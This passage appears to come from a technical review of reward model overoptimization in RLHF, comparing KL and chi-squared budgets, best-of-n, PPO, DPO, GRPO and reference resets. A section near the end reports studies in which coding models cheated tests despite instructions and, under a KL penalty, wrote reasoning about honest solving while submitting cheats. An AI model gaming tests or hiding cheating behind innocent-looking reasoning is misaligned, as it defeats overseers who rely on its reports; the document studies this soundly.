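| Score t | KL cost if P(r > t) = t⁻³ (nats) | KL cost if P(r > t) = e⁻ᵗ (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the policy with the heavy-tailed reward produces an extreme response once in 100,000 times and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. If gold reward is light-tailed, a KL this small can hardly change its average. Proxy reward then grows without limit while quality stays where it started, an outcome Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

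The theorem requires the reward to have a finite mean and to depend only on the finished response, which is normally true in RLHF. It doesn't require errors to be independent of quality. However, it only shows that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both proxy reward and KL, and they note that a bounded reward rules the problem out. A model with a limited response length has finitely many possible scores, so its reward is technically bounded. In practice, the problem depends on whether the scores look heavy-tailed over the range a policy can reach.

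Researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, as did the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. Using the best one in 1% of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise mean reward by less than 0.03.

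Two models and a limited search can't rule out rare extreme scores, but later work also suggests light tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) notes that common open reward models look approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, so it studies heavy tails in RLHF by transforming the scores to create them.

If the error is heavy-tailed but independent of quality, gold reward under best-of-n or a score threshold can rise and then sink back to its starting level, but it can't go lower, because for any given error a better response is still more likely to be selected. Gold reward did fall below that level in the first round of Wolf and colleagues' PPO experiment, which suggests that error and quality are dependent. This isn't decisive, because PPO can also damage a policy in ways unrelated to the reward, but Kwa and colleagues likewise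 conclude that such dependence best explains Gao's curves.

One of the paper's examples shows how little the reward model's error needs to depend on true quality for gold reward to fall as proxy reward rises. Gold reward is standard normal. The reward model scores responses perfectly, except that mediocre ones, with gold reward between −1 and 1, get an added error with mean zero and standard deviation 2. Mean gold reward is about 0.74 among responses with a proxy reward of at least 1, but only 0.34 among those scoring at least 3, because most of these are mediocre responses with large positive errors. This drop occurs even though the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. At very high thresholds the mean rises again toward 1, not 0 as the paper states, because even among mediocre responses the better ones are more likely to pass.

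### Chi-squared divergence as a budget

If the problem comes from responses that were rare under the reference policy, a budget could penalize making them common more heavily. Let w be the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. KL divergence is the average of ln w under the policy, and chi-squared divergence is one less than the average of w. Suppose a policy raises the probability of a one-in-a-million response to one half and keeps the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. The KL divergence is then 6.2 nats, and the chi-squared divergence is about 250,000.

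Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee based on this quantity. If gold and proxy rewards have correlation ρ > 0 among reference responses, then, with each gain measured in standard deviations of its own reward,

gold gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)]

The proof splits the standardized proxy reward into ρ times the standardized gold reward and a remainder uncorrelated with the gold reward. A policy's gain in any quantity equals the covariance, among reference responses, of that quantity with w, the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. The variance of w among reference responses is χ², so the remainder can contribute at most √((1 − ρ²)·χ²) to the proxy gain.

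In the example with padded answers, the guarantee is close to the truth:

| β | KL (nats) | χ² | Guaranteed gold gain (s.d.) | Actual gold gain (s.d.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 0.63 | 0.41 | 1.4 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3.0 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 0.33 | 1.59 | 14.7 | −0.24 | −0.23 |

Among these four settings, the one with the highest guarantee is also the true peak.

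Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They show that a reward model's average error on a new policy's responses is at most about √(1 + χ²) times its root-mean-square error on reference responses. If rewards range over an interval of length R, a KL penalty alone lets a response's probability grow by a factor of up to about exp(R/β). Adding a chi-squared penalty lowers that limit to roughly 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit drops from about 22,000 to about 11.

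In one example, a safe response has a true reward of 0.5, and two rare responses have true rewards of 1 and 0. The preference data may contain neither rare response, so the fitted reward model may confuse them. If it does, and each has a reference probability of 0.05% while the safe response has 50%, the KL-penalized policy at β = 0.05 gives the worthless response about 96% of the time. With both penalties, it does so about 0.5% of the time.

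The advantage is smaller in experiments. Huang and colleagues compared their method on summarization with DPO, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4o as the judge and ran three seeds per setting.

| β | Passes over the data | Win rate with chi-squared term | Win rate with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
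| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF experiment, with five seeds, the median gold reward at the best coefficient was 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with a KL penalty, a statistically indistinguishable difference. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training with no penalty lowered the score to 9.16, so nearly all the benefit came from having a penalty at all. A badly chosen coefficient β does much less harm with the chi-squared penalty, but at equal β that penalty also keeps the policy much closer to the reference in KL. The results therefore don't show that it gives better quality at the same KL.

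KL also has practical advantages over chi-squared divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues grant that the usual KL penalty is easy to calculate and seems to work well for language models. A trainer can get a usable estimate of KL from a moderate number of samples and subtract each token's contribution from the reward. Chi-squared divergence is harder to estimate because it depends heavily on a few extreme samples. If 1% of responses have a log-ratio of 20, they add 0.2 to the KL and nearly five million to χ². Huang and colleagues keep a KL term in their own method because a pure chi-squared penalty can push probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the derivation that lets them train without a reward model.

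The guarantee is also of little use at the distances where RLHF operates. Since χ² is always at least exp(KL) − 1, the least-optimized of the three Stiennon policies, at 3.8 nats, has a χ² of at least 44. With a correlation of 0.8, the term subtracted in Laidlaw's formula is at least 4 standard deviations, while a normally distributed proxy reward can gain at most 2.8 at that KL. Because the formula allows for the worst errors compatible with the correlation, it guarantees no improvement here, although the policy may well have improved. KL is still the more practical budget for a sweep, but because it is an average, it can stay low even when a few responses have become millions of times more likely, so the largest log-ratios are worth recording too.

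## Do best-of-n, PPO and DPO start to exploit at the same KL?

They don't. Quality peaks at a much larger KL under PPO than under best-of-n, even when both start from the same policy and optimize the same reward model. DPO's peak depends on β, model size and training time, and the main studies of DPO didn't run PPO or best-of-n alongside it. The studies of all three methods measure average quality and don't count individual exploits, so they show where quality peaks but not when particular exploits begin.

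### Best-of-n against PPO

Gao and colleagues ran best-of-n and PPO against the same proxy reward models. PPO used far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach a given improvement and to overoptimize to the same degree.

Doubling n in best-of-n adds at most 0.7 nats of KL, while doubling the number of PPO steps without a KL penalty roughly quadruples the KL. PPO's KL probably quadruples because, for small changes, KL is proportional to the square of the distance the policy has moved. If successive updates push in similar directions, distance grows in proportion to the number of steps, and KL grows with the square of that number. Updates in random directions would partly cancel, so KL would grow only in proportion to the number of steps. Most of PPO's KL therefore seems to come from steady drift rather than noise in individual updates.

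Best-of-n can't reach the KL distances at which some PPO runs fail. In Wolf and colleagues' first round, gold reward fell below its starting level at 200 nats, and best-of-n would need around 10⁸⁷ samples to reach that distance.

When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, best-of-n and PPO looked much more alike. PPO still needed a larger rise in proxy reward early on to match best-of-n's gold reward, but it later peaked at a higher gold reward.

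A KL budget tuned for one method is therefore a poor guide to the other. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* uses the term "hacking threshold" for the setting beyond which gold reward falls while proxy reward and KL keep rising. If the threshold for best-of-n is n = 50, the standard formula gives a KL of 2.9 nats. A PPO run stopped at 2.9 nats would probably end long before its gold reward peaks.

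### Where the extra KL goes

Gao and colleagues attribute the difference partly to changes that add KL without affecting either reward. The chain rule for KL divergence makes this precise by splitting a policy's KL into two parts:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = KL between the two policies' distributions of proxy scores + average KL among responses with the same score

The first part is the least KL that could produce the policy's distribution of scores. Best-of-n's KL consists only of this part, because it selects by score alone and so keeps the reference policy's proportions among responses with the same score. The exact solution of the penalized objective also keeps these proportions. PPO changes a network's weights, which can alter wording, format and much else that doesn't affect the reward model's score.

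Suppose the reference policy opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and the reward model scores both the same. A policy that drifts to "Sure" every time adds 0.69 nats of KL without raising its reward. Twenty independent habits of this kind would add 13.9 nats, more than the total KL of best-of-n with n = 60,000.

Best-of-n also wastes little KL in the first part. The inference-time paper introduces a variant called best-of-Poisson, which sets the number of samples to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. With proxy scores converted to ranks, its KL is within 0.007 nats of the exact solution's at the same average rank. A similar calculation for ordinary best-of-n gives a gap of less than 0.03 nats at every n. This fits Aouad and colleagues' near-identical results for best-of-n and the exact solution. The objective that PPO approximates doesn't require the extra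 KL, so the extra must come from how PPO optimizes that objective.

PPO's extra KL may still lower true quality, for example by making answers less accurate in ways that the reward model can't detect. Gao and colleagues didn't measure how much of PPO's KL went into changes irrelevant to the reward, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

### The best-of-n formula overstates KL

The gap between the methods is, if anything, wider than Gao's charts show. The charts use the standard formula for best-of-n's KL, which gives an upper bound, so best-of-n may reach the same quality at a smaller KL than the one plotted.

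Beirami and colleagues show that the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two reference samples are identical. At n = 1,000, that probability has to be well below one in two million for the bound to guarantee an accurate figure.

At large n, the reference probability of the top-scoring response matters most. If that probability is ε, the true KL cannot exceed ln(1/ε), but the formula's value keeps growing with n. With ε = 20%, the limit is 1.61 nats, while the formula gives 2.05 nats at n = 20. When the team tested Gemma 9B on the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the formula was loose even at about 20 samples. They propose a replacement that uses the reference probability of the response best-of-n picks.

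On prompts with short answers, a sweep by the standard formula may therefore report several nats of movement after the policy has stopped changing.

### DPO, IPO and SLiC

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but quality still rises and then falls. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, identity preference optimization (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC).

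All three methods depend on how much training has raised the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, relative to the reference policy. Multiply that change by β and call the result x. The losses are then:

| Method | Loss on one preference pair | Effect of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | ln(1 + exp(−x)) | Keeps pushing x up, ever more weakly |
| IPO | (x − 1)² | Pushes x to 1 and pulls it back if it overshoots |
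| SLiC | max(0, 1 − x) | Pushes x up to 1, then stops |

The team trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset on 256 held-out prompts. The team evaluated the policies four times during one pass through the data (an epoch) and again at the end.

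For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL grew. With small β, which allows large KL, most runs did best after only 25% of the epoch, then got worse as KL kept rising. A developer who trains for the usual full epoch could therefore pass the peak without repeating any examples. The researchers saw a similar rise and fall with DPO and SLiC when they trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on a dialogue dataset.

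IPO resisted overoptimization better than DPO and SLiC, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or none. This is partly because it generally reached a lower KL at the same β. The paper links IPO's stability to its fixed margin, but SLiC also stops pushing pairs apart at a fixed margin, and it behaved much like DPO. IPO may be more stable because it also pulls pairs back when they overshoot the margin.

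Model size mattered more with DPO than with PPO. Under the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL and began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest model was the least prone to overoptimization. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size hardly changed the KL at which true reward peaked, but that a larger reward model raised it. In DPO one network is both the policy and the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model, which may explain the difference.

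The shape of DPO's win-rate curve gives no good reason to group DPO with PPO. Rafailov and colleagues fitted Gao's RL formula to the win rates, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the square root of KL, fitted about as well as the RL formula, and Gao's best-of-n formula is a quadratic in d. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the KL at which the win rate peaks is known only roughly.

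The usual training statistics did not predict the decline in win rate. For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the policy's accuracy at ranking preference pairs had little relation to win rate. For IPO the relation was weak, and it existed only because larger models did better on both. Win rate still rose and then fell when length was penalized.

### Overoptimizing without a reward model

A DPO policy has an implicit reward for every response, β · ln(π/π₀), up to a constant for each prompt. Training adjusts this reward only through comparisons between responses in the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues argue that training can therefore move probability to responses outside the dataset.

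In the following invented example, the data contain one comparison, and a third response never appears in them:

| Policy | Preferred | Rejected | Absent from the data | DPO loss at β = 0.1 | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Policy A | 50% | 5% | 45% | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Policy B | 5% | 0.5% | 94.5% | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Policy A has learned what the developer wanted, while policy B almost always gives a response that nobody has judged. Both make the preferred response ten times as likely as the rejected one, so DPO gives them exactly the same loss, even though B has moved three times as far in KL.

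In the paper's example, one labeler prefers the first of three responses to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and the third is in neither comparison. If the reference policy gives the first two equal probability, any policy that also does so minimizes the loss, whether it gives them half the probability each or almost none. With real datasets, there are far more possible responses than comparisons, so many policies can fit the same data.

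The argument shows that the loss permits such policies, but training may not produce them. To test whether it does, the team used a small decision tree with three choices at each branch. They trained a recurrent network on three example paths and then on a single preference between two of them. With each method, substantial probability moved to paths absent from the data and concentrated on a few of them. The amount that moved varied considerably between repeated DPO runs. One preference is an extreme case, and a tiny network on a tree may generalize quite differently from a language model.

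An appendix to the paper suggests why small β makes this worse. It treats the model's score for each next token as an estimate, Q, of the value of everything that could follow. The value of a partial response is then β · ln(Σ exp(Q/β)), summed over all possible next tokens. As β shrinks, this approaches the highest Q, so a token that never appeared in training can dominate the estimate if its Q is too high by chance.

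The team found that win rates improved at first as the probability of the preferred responses fell, then declined as it fell further, so a falling probability is not in itself a sign of harm. Some decline is expected, because developers usually train the reference policy on the preferred responses before DPO begins, and most movement away from that policy therefore makes those responses less likely.

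PPO also lacks data about unfamiliar responses, so its reward model has to extrapolate to score them. But PPO samples responses from the current policy during training, and if the reward model gives an unfamiliar response a low score, PPO makes it rarer. Offline DPO doesn't sample, so it can't correct such a response even if a reward model trained on the same data would have given it a low score.

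### Online and offline training at matched KL

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolated the effect of sampling by using the IPO loss both offline and online. The offline version trained on a fixed dataset of pairs. The online version trained on new pairs sampled from the current policy and labeled by a proxy preference model. They trained this model on the same fixed dataset, so the online version had no additional gold labels.

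The policy and the proxy each had 770 million parameters, and an 11-billion-parameter preference model provided the gold judgements. The team used four datasets, covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and open-ended chat. They measured each policy's win rate on 2,048 prompts against a policy trained directly on the gold model.

Both versions' win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. At the same KL, the online version generally had the higher win rate, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. The gap was widest for summarization and helpfulness. The offline version even had an advantage in tuning, because the team pooled its results from several learning rates, values of β and training lengths, but used one fixed configuration for the online version.

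The team then tested several explanations for the gap, including that the online version saw a wider range of responses or better ones. To test range, they saved every pair the online version had generated, shuffled them, and trained the offline version on them. This barely helped on three of the datasets, although it closed much of the gap on chat. Shuffling did harm only when it was heavy, so the data apparently need to come from roughly the current policy. To test quality, they trained offline on pairs written by the finished online policies, which improved the starting policy only slightly.

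The online version's labels were more accurate, since the proxy ranked responses better than offline policies of the same size did. But among offline policies, ranking accuracy did not correlate with the quality of the responses they wrote, so accuracy alone can't explain the gap. Offline training did improve with data close to the starting policy's own output, which resembles the first stage of online training.

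These results probably apply to other methods that sample during training, but Tang and colleagues did not run PPO. Their KL figures are also rough because they used only one response to each of 256 prompts.

### Comparisons with GRPO

Many developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a variant, Dr. GRPO, with a new method called SignCert-PO, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained to summarize Reddit posts. Raising β kept Dr. GRPO at lower KL, but at every setting its gold reward peaked lower than SignCert-PO's, which peaked at a moderate KL.

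SignCert-PO suppresses updates where the reward model looks unreliable. The paper argues that a KL penalty controls how far a policy moves but not in which direction. If so, two reinforcement learning methods can differ at the same KL even with the same reward model. The evidence comes from the method's developers and covers one small model, so it supports the general point more strongly than it supports the size of the method's advantage.

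*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares GRPO with offline DPO at β = 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, measuring how often the models produce audio settings in a strict format on unfamiliar requests. DPO broke down at low β, while GRPO kept to the format. This isn't a test of reward model exploitation, because GRPO's penalty for a broken format came from a fixed rule, not a learned reward model. The result does fit the explanation of DPO's failures, since GRPO was penalized for malformed answers it had sampled itself, while DPO trained only on the answers in its dataset. The sweep matched the methods by β, not by KL, and neither 2026 comparison includes best-of-n.

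### Better axes than KL

Matching by KL makes sense when the developer wants to stay close to the reference policy, for instance to preserve the original model's abilities. But it can't show which method exploits the reward model more, because a method with lower quality at 10 nats may have exploited more errors, or most of its KL may come from wording changes like replacing "Certainly" with "Sure".

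Stretching the KL axis moves a peak sideways but doesn't change its height. Tang's finding that online training peaked higher is therefore stronger evidence than a lead at any particular KL, provided each sweep ran far enough to reach its peak.

For methods that optimize the same reward model, proxy reward is a better horizontal axis than KL. It is the quantity they optimize, and changes that the reward model ignores don't affect it. A related measure is the gold reward lost per unit of proxy reward gained past the peak. In the earlier example with padded answers, lowering β from 0.63 to 0.33 raised mean proxy reward from 0.80 to 1.31 and lowered mean gold reward from 0.50 to 0.17, a loss of about 0.65 gold per unit of proxy. If the policy had also switched entirely to "Sure", the KL at the peak would have risen from 0.41 to 1.10 nats, but this ratio would be unchanged.

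Near the peak, the ratio divides one small difference by another, so noise can dominate it. The ratio also changes with distance past the peak, so a fair comparison uses the same range of proxy reward for each method. The scores have to come from the same reward model, or at least share a scale.

DPO is awkward on this axis because its implicit reward is a restatement of how far it has moved. Averaging β · ln(π/π₀) over the policy's responses, and subtracting the average over the reference policy's, gives

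gain in implicit reward = β · [KL(π ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π)]

So a chart of gold reward against DPO's own reward is largely another KL chart. A researcher can instead train a separate reward model on the same preference pairs and use it to score every method's responses. But DPO never optimized against that model, so a fall in gold reward at a given score means something slightly different for DPO than for PPO. The DPO policy may have drifted into responses that the separate model correctly scores low. In that case, proxy and gold reward fall together, and the ratio has no useful meaning.

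## Do checkpoints of one run give the same chart as separate runs with different penalties?

Checkpoints of one run sometimes give the same chart as separate runs with different penalties. Gao and colleagues trained PPO policies with several KL penalties and found that gold reward depended only on the KL a policy had reached, so either design would have given the same curve. In newer summarization experiments, gold reward also depended on how the policy reached that KL.

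Plotting checkpoints takes only one training run, but all the points share that run's history. If the policy picks up an exploit at step 300, later checkpoints will usually show it too, especially if the run has locked in to it. Ten checkpoints therefore provide much less information than ten independent runs.

Testing seven fixed values of β with three seeds each takes 21 runs. Each run is trained separately, but it may stop short of the exact solution for its β. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) measured this shortfall with a 124-million-parameter model trained to continue stories in a positive tone. The reward came from a classifier trained on product reviews, not from a reward model trained on comparisons. The team estimated the exact solution's reward by reweighting many continuations from the reference policy. After PPO had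 trained on 2 million continuations, the number used in the main experiments, the policy's reward was still well below the best available at the same KL. Longer training closed most of the gap.

Some runs would miss the exact solution however long they trained. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that widely used public libraries compute the gradient of the KL penalty incorrectly, so training doesn't optimize the intended objective. One such mistake is to average ln(π/π₀) over sampled responses and then differentiate that average as if the samples were fixed. The resulting gradient is zero on average, so the penalty does nothing. Differentiating another common estimate, π₀/π − 1 − ln(π₀/π), in the same way gives the gradient of KL(π₀ ‖ π), with the two policies swapped. The optimal policy is then proportional to π₀/(c − r) for some constant c, instead of π₀ · exp(r/β).

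### When the two designs agree in theory

Suppose each small training step changed the log-probability of every response in proportion to r − r̄, its reward minus the policy's average reward. The exact solution changes the same way as 1/β grows, so a run without a penalty would pass through the exact solution for every β in turn. Its checkpoints would match separate runs trained to convergence, each with a fixed β.

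Ordinary gradient ascent doesn't follow this path. It learns from the responses the policy samples, so a rare response gets little reinforcement even if its reward is high. In the simplest case, the policy has a separate number (a logit) for each response, and it exponentiates and normalizes these numbers to get probabilities. The logit of response y then changes at the rate π(y) · (r(y) − r̄), and the extra factor π(y) makes the run leave the path.

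The earlier example with plain, careful and padded answers shows how large the difference can be. The table compares the exact solution with unpenalized gradient ascent at the same KL:

| KL (nats) | Padded: exact | Padded: gradient | Proxy: exact | Proxy: gradient | Gold: exact | Gold: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 10% | 1% | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 0.69 | 16% | 0.9% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
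| 1.19 | 28% | 0.4% | 1.17 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.99 |

Gold reward would peak at 0.41 nats across fixed-coefficient runs trained to convergence, as before, but at 1.19 nats across checkpoints of the single run, where the peak would be almost twice as high. Padded answers eventually take over in both designs because they have the highest proxy reward. But careful answers start out 29 times as common as padded ones, so gradient ascent makes them nearly universal first. A real language model shares its weights across responses, so the difference between the designs could be much smaller, or even reversed if padding generalizes easily.

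### Gao's experiment with KL penalties

Gao and colleagues varied only the penalty, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. With the larger penalties, KL levelled off during training, but the gold reward curves coincided when plotted against KL. A penalty made gold reward settle earlier, much as stopping the unpenalized run early would have.

At the same KL, penalized policies had a higher proxy reward than unpenalized ones but no measurable advantage in gold reward, so the gap between proxy and gold reward was larger. The higher proxy reward is expected, because a penalty discourages changes that add KL without earning proxy reward. The two designs can therefore agree on a chart of gold reward against KL and disagree on a chart of gold reward against proxy reward, even though proxy reward is otherwise the better axis for comparing methods.

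Gao and colleagues warn that this result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", and they mostly used default PPO settings. They also note that PPO already implicitly penalizes moving far from a recent version of the policy, which slows the growth of KL from the reference policy. They did not know why this implicit penalty seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit one.

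### Resetting the reference policy

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested an explicit penalty on distance from a recent policy. Every 200 training steps they performed a "reference reset", replacing the reference policy in the penalty with the current policy. In their charts, they still measured KL from the initial policy.

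The main task was summarizing Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold judgements and labeled about 278,000 pairs of summaries for training the proxies. The policies learned with Dr. GRPO, the variant of GRPO described earlier. The table gives each policy's win rate against the dataset's reference summaries, according to the gold model:

| Policy | Before RL | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
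|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped in three of the four cases and made almost no difference in the fourth. For Pythia 1B, the team also plotted gold reward against KL, and resets gave a better trade-off than any fixed β they tried.

In theory, resetting the reference should only weaken the penalty. Each stage multiplies a response's probability by exp(r/β) before normalizing, so k stages multiply it by exp(kr/β), the same factor as in the exact solution for a single run at β/k. To test this, the team compared resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed reference at β = 0.06, which should match after five stages. By step 1,200, one stage past that point, proxy rewards were similar, but gold reward was significantly higher with resets.

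They also tried keeping the original reference policy and lowering the coefficient to β/i in stage i. If every stage converges, this schedule and resets have the same exact solution at the end of each stage. The schedule did notably better than a constant β but not as well as resets. Three procedures with the same exact solution therefore reached different gold rewards, which is hard to explain if only that solution matters.

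Ackermann and colleagues think resets work better because the penalty then holds the policy close to the flat maximum it found in the previous stage, while a falling β doesn't. At a flat maximum, small changes to the policy's weights barely alter the proxy reward. At a sharp one, the reward model may be giving very different scores to similar responses, which is more likely to be an error than a real difference in quality. In a Pythia 1B run, the size of the gradient jumped after each reset, then shrank along with the reward model's error on the policy's own responses. The supporting proof assumes continuous actions and a normally distributed policy, so for language models the evidence is experimental.

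The advantage of resets didn't carry over to a second task, in which models followed general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset and GPT-4.1 Nano judged the responses. Resets reached a win rate of 17.4% with 0.5 billion parameters, compared with 16.9% for an ordinary KL penalty. The rates were 27.1% and 27.6% with 1.5 billion parameters, and 49.2% and 52.8% with 3 billion. The team repeated the whole 1.5-billion-parameter pipeline twice, and resets did worse in one repetition and better in the other. The experiments used the penalty code from TRL, one of the libraries that *A Comedy of Estimators* identifies as having incorrect gradients, so the fixed-β runs may not have been converging to the exact solution.

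These results don't directly contradict Gao's, because Gao and colleagues varied β between runs but never changed the reference policy or lowered β during a run. PPO's implicit penalty also works a little like very frequent resets, and Ackermann's version of Dr. GRPO, which makes one update per batch, has no equivalent. That could explain why the explicit penalty mattered less in Gao's experiment, though nobody has tested this by running both algorithms on the same task.

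### How a penalty changes the form of an exploit

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that β can also change how a model describes its exploits. They trained models on hard coding problems, using a programmatic reward, mainly for passing tests, instead of a learned reward model. The prompt described three ways to cheat the tests and told the models not to use them, but the models learned to cheat anyway.

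A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model trained with a KL penalty of β = 0.02 cheated about as often as one trained with no penalty, but it was much more likely to write reasoning about solving the problem honestly and then submit a cheat. The team saw a similar difference at 32 billion parameters, but said they had too few runs to attribute it to the penalty.

In a follow-up, *Preliminary investigation* (2026), UK AISI repeated the comparison at 32 billion parameters with three seeds, and the penalized runs consistently showed more of this mismatch between reasoning and output. For a Qwen model of the same size, run with a single seed, the mismatch rate was about 70% without a penalty and nearly 100% with a penalty.

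The researchers hypothesize that these cheats are simple enough to carry out without reasoning about them. If so, describing the cheat earns no reward, and the penalty pulls the reasoning back towards the reference policy's usual style, which is an honest attempt at the problem. When they applied the penalty only to the code, the rate of mismatch fell by about half, so the penalty on reasoning seems to be an important part of the cause, but not all of it.

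In a sweep from β = 0 to β = 0.1, Golechha and colleagues also found that models learned to cheat faster at lower values of β. They did not match runs by KL, so the experiments can't show whether two policies at the same KL would describe their cheating differently. If researchers running a sweep date the onset of an exploit by looking for mentions of cheating in the model's reasoning, a model trained with the penalty can appear to start cheating later, or never, even when it cheats just as often.

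### Aiming for a KL instead of choosing β

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore set a target KL and let β adjust during training:

error = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β · (1 + 0.1 · error)

If the policy has moved too far, β rises and pulls it back, and if it hasn't moved far enough, β falls. Each update changes β by at most 2%, so halving it takes at least 35 updates. The team aimed for a KL of 10 nats when training for positive sentiment and 6 nats for vivid description.

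This lets a researcher choose the points on the KL axis directly and compare seeds at nearly the same distance, but each point still requires a separate run. A run's final β is also a poor guide to its earlier values, since β may have risen and fallen several times. Ackermann's experiment with a falling β suggests that these changes can affect gold reward.

### Imitating other penalties without retraining

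Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, imitate a whole sweep with a single trained policy. If π_β is the exact solution at β, then the exact solution at β/m is proportional to

π₀(y)^(1−m) · π_β(y)^m

Setting m = 0 gives the reference policy and m = 1 gives the trained policy. Values in between imitate a stronger penalty than the one used in training, and values above 1 imitate a weaker one.

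Normalizing this formula over all possible responses is impractical, so the method applies it one token at a time. At each position it adds m times the trained model's logits to (1 − m) times the reference model's, then samples the next token from the result. This is an approximation because it ignores how each token affects the rewards available later.

An invented example shows why that matters for finding exploits. Half of the reference policy's answers open with "Sure", and all of these have a proxy reward of 0.5. The other half open with "Certainly". Of these, 10% contain an exploit with a reward of 2, and the rest have a reward of 0. At β = 1, the exact solution still uses the two openings about equally often. At β = 0.25, 97% of its answers contain the exploit. Extrapolating from β = 1 with m = 4 leaves the choice of opening almost unchanged, so only 49% of answers contain the exploit.

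The approximation worked fairly well in practice. Liu and colleagues used a learned reward model and β = 0.1 to train a model to summarize Reddit posts, then imitated models trained with β from 0.2 down to 0.01. They also trained a separate model at each value. A larger language model, PaLM 2, judged 1,000 summaries from each, and the win rates of the imitated and retrained models generally agreed, even at values of m above 1. In both sets, the results indicated that a β below 0.1 would have been better.

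Imitated and retrained models agreed less closely on another measure, how often a model gives the preferred summary in a pair a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one, and the gap grew as m increased. In a separate demonstration with a chat model, text began to lose coherence at m = 10. An exploit-like behaviour that appears only at large m could therefore come from the extrapolation and might not appear in a model trained at the corresponding β.

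The method doubles decoding time and memory, since both models have to run. Liu and colleagues suggest using it to find promising values of β and retraining only at those. The method also shares the main weakness of a checkpoint trajectory, because every point depends on what one training run happened to learn.

### When each design is enough

Checkpoints of one run are enough to decide when to stop that kind of run, because the policy a developer would release is itself a checkpoint. They are also reasonable for roughly locating the peak under unpenalized PPO, since Gao's result suggests that a penalty wouldn't move it much. Treating the curve as typical still requires a few repeats with different seeds.

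Separate runs are necessary to answer questions about β itself, such as whether a stronger penalty delays an exploit or changes its form. Each run should continue until KL and proxy reward level off. Otherwise, a difference between runs with different values of β may only mean that one was further from finishing.

Saving checkpoints during each of the separate runs gives both charts with little extra work, as in Rafailov and colleagues' DPO sweep. If the curves of gold reward against KL coincide for two or three widely spaced values of β, checkpoints from one run can reasonably replace separate runs at the values in between. These curves show only average quality, so the frequency of each exploit needs the same comparison. Decoding-time mixing is good enough for choosing which values of β to train, particularly between the reference policy and the trained one, but the onset of an exploit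 at a weaker penalty should be measured on a model trained with that penalty.

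## Which exploits appear first as optimization increases?

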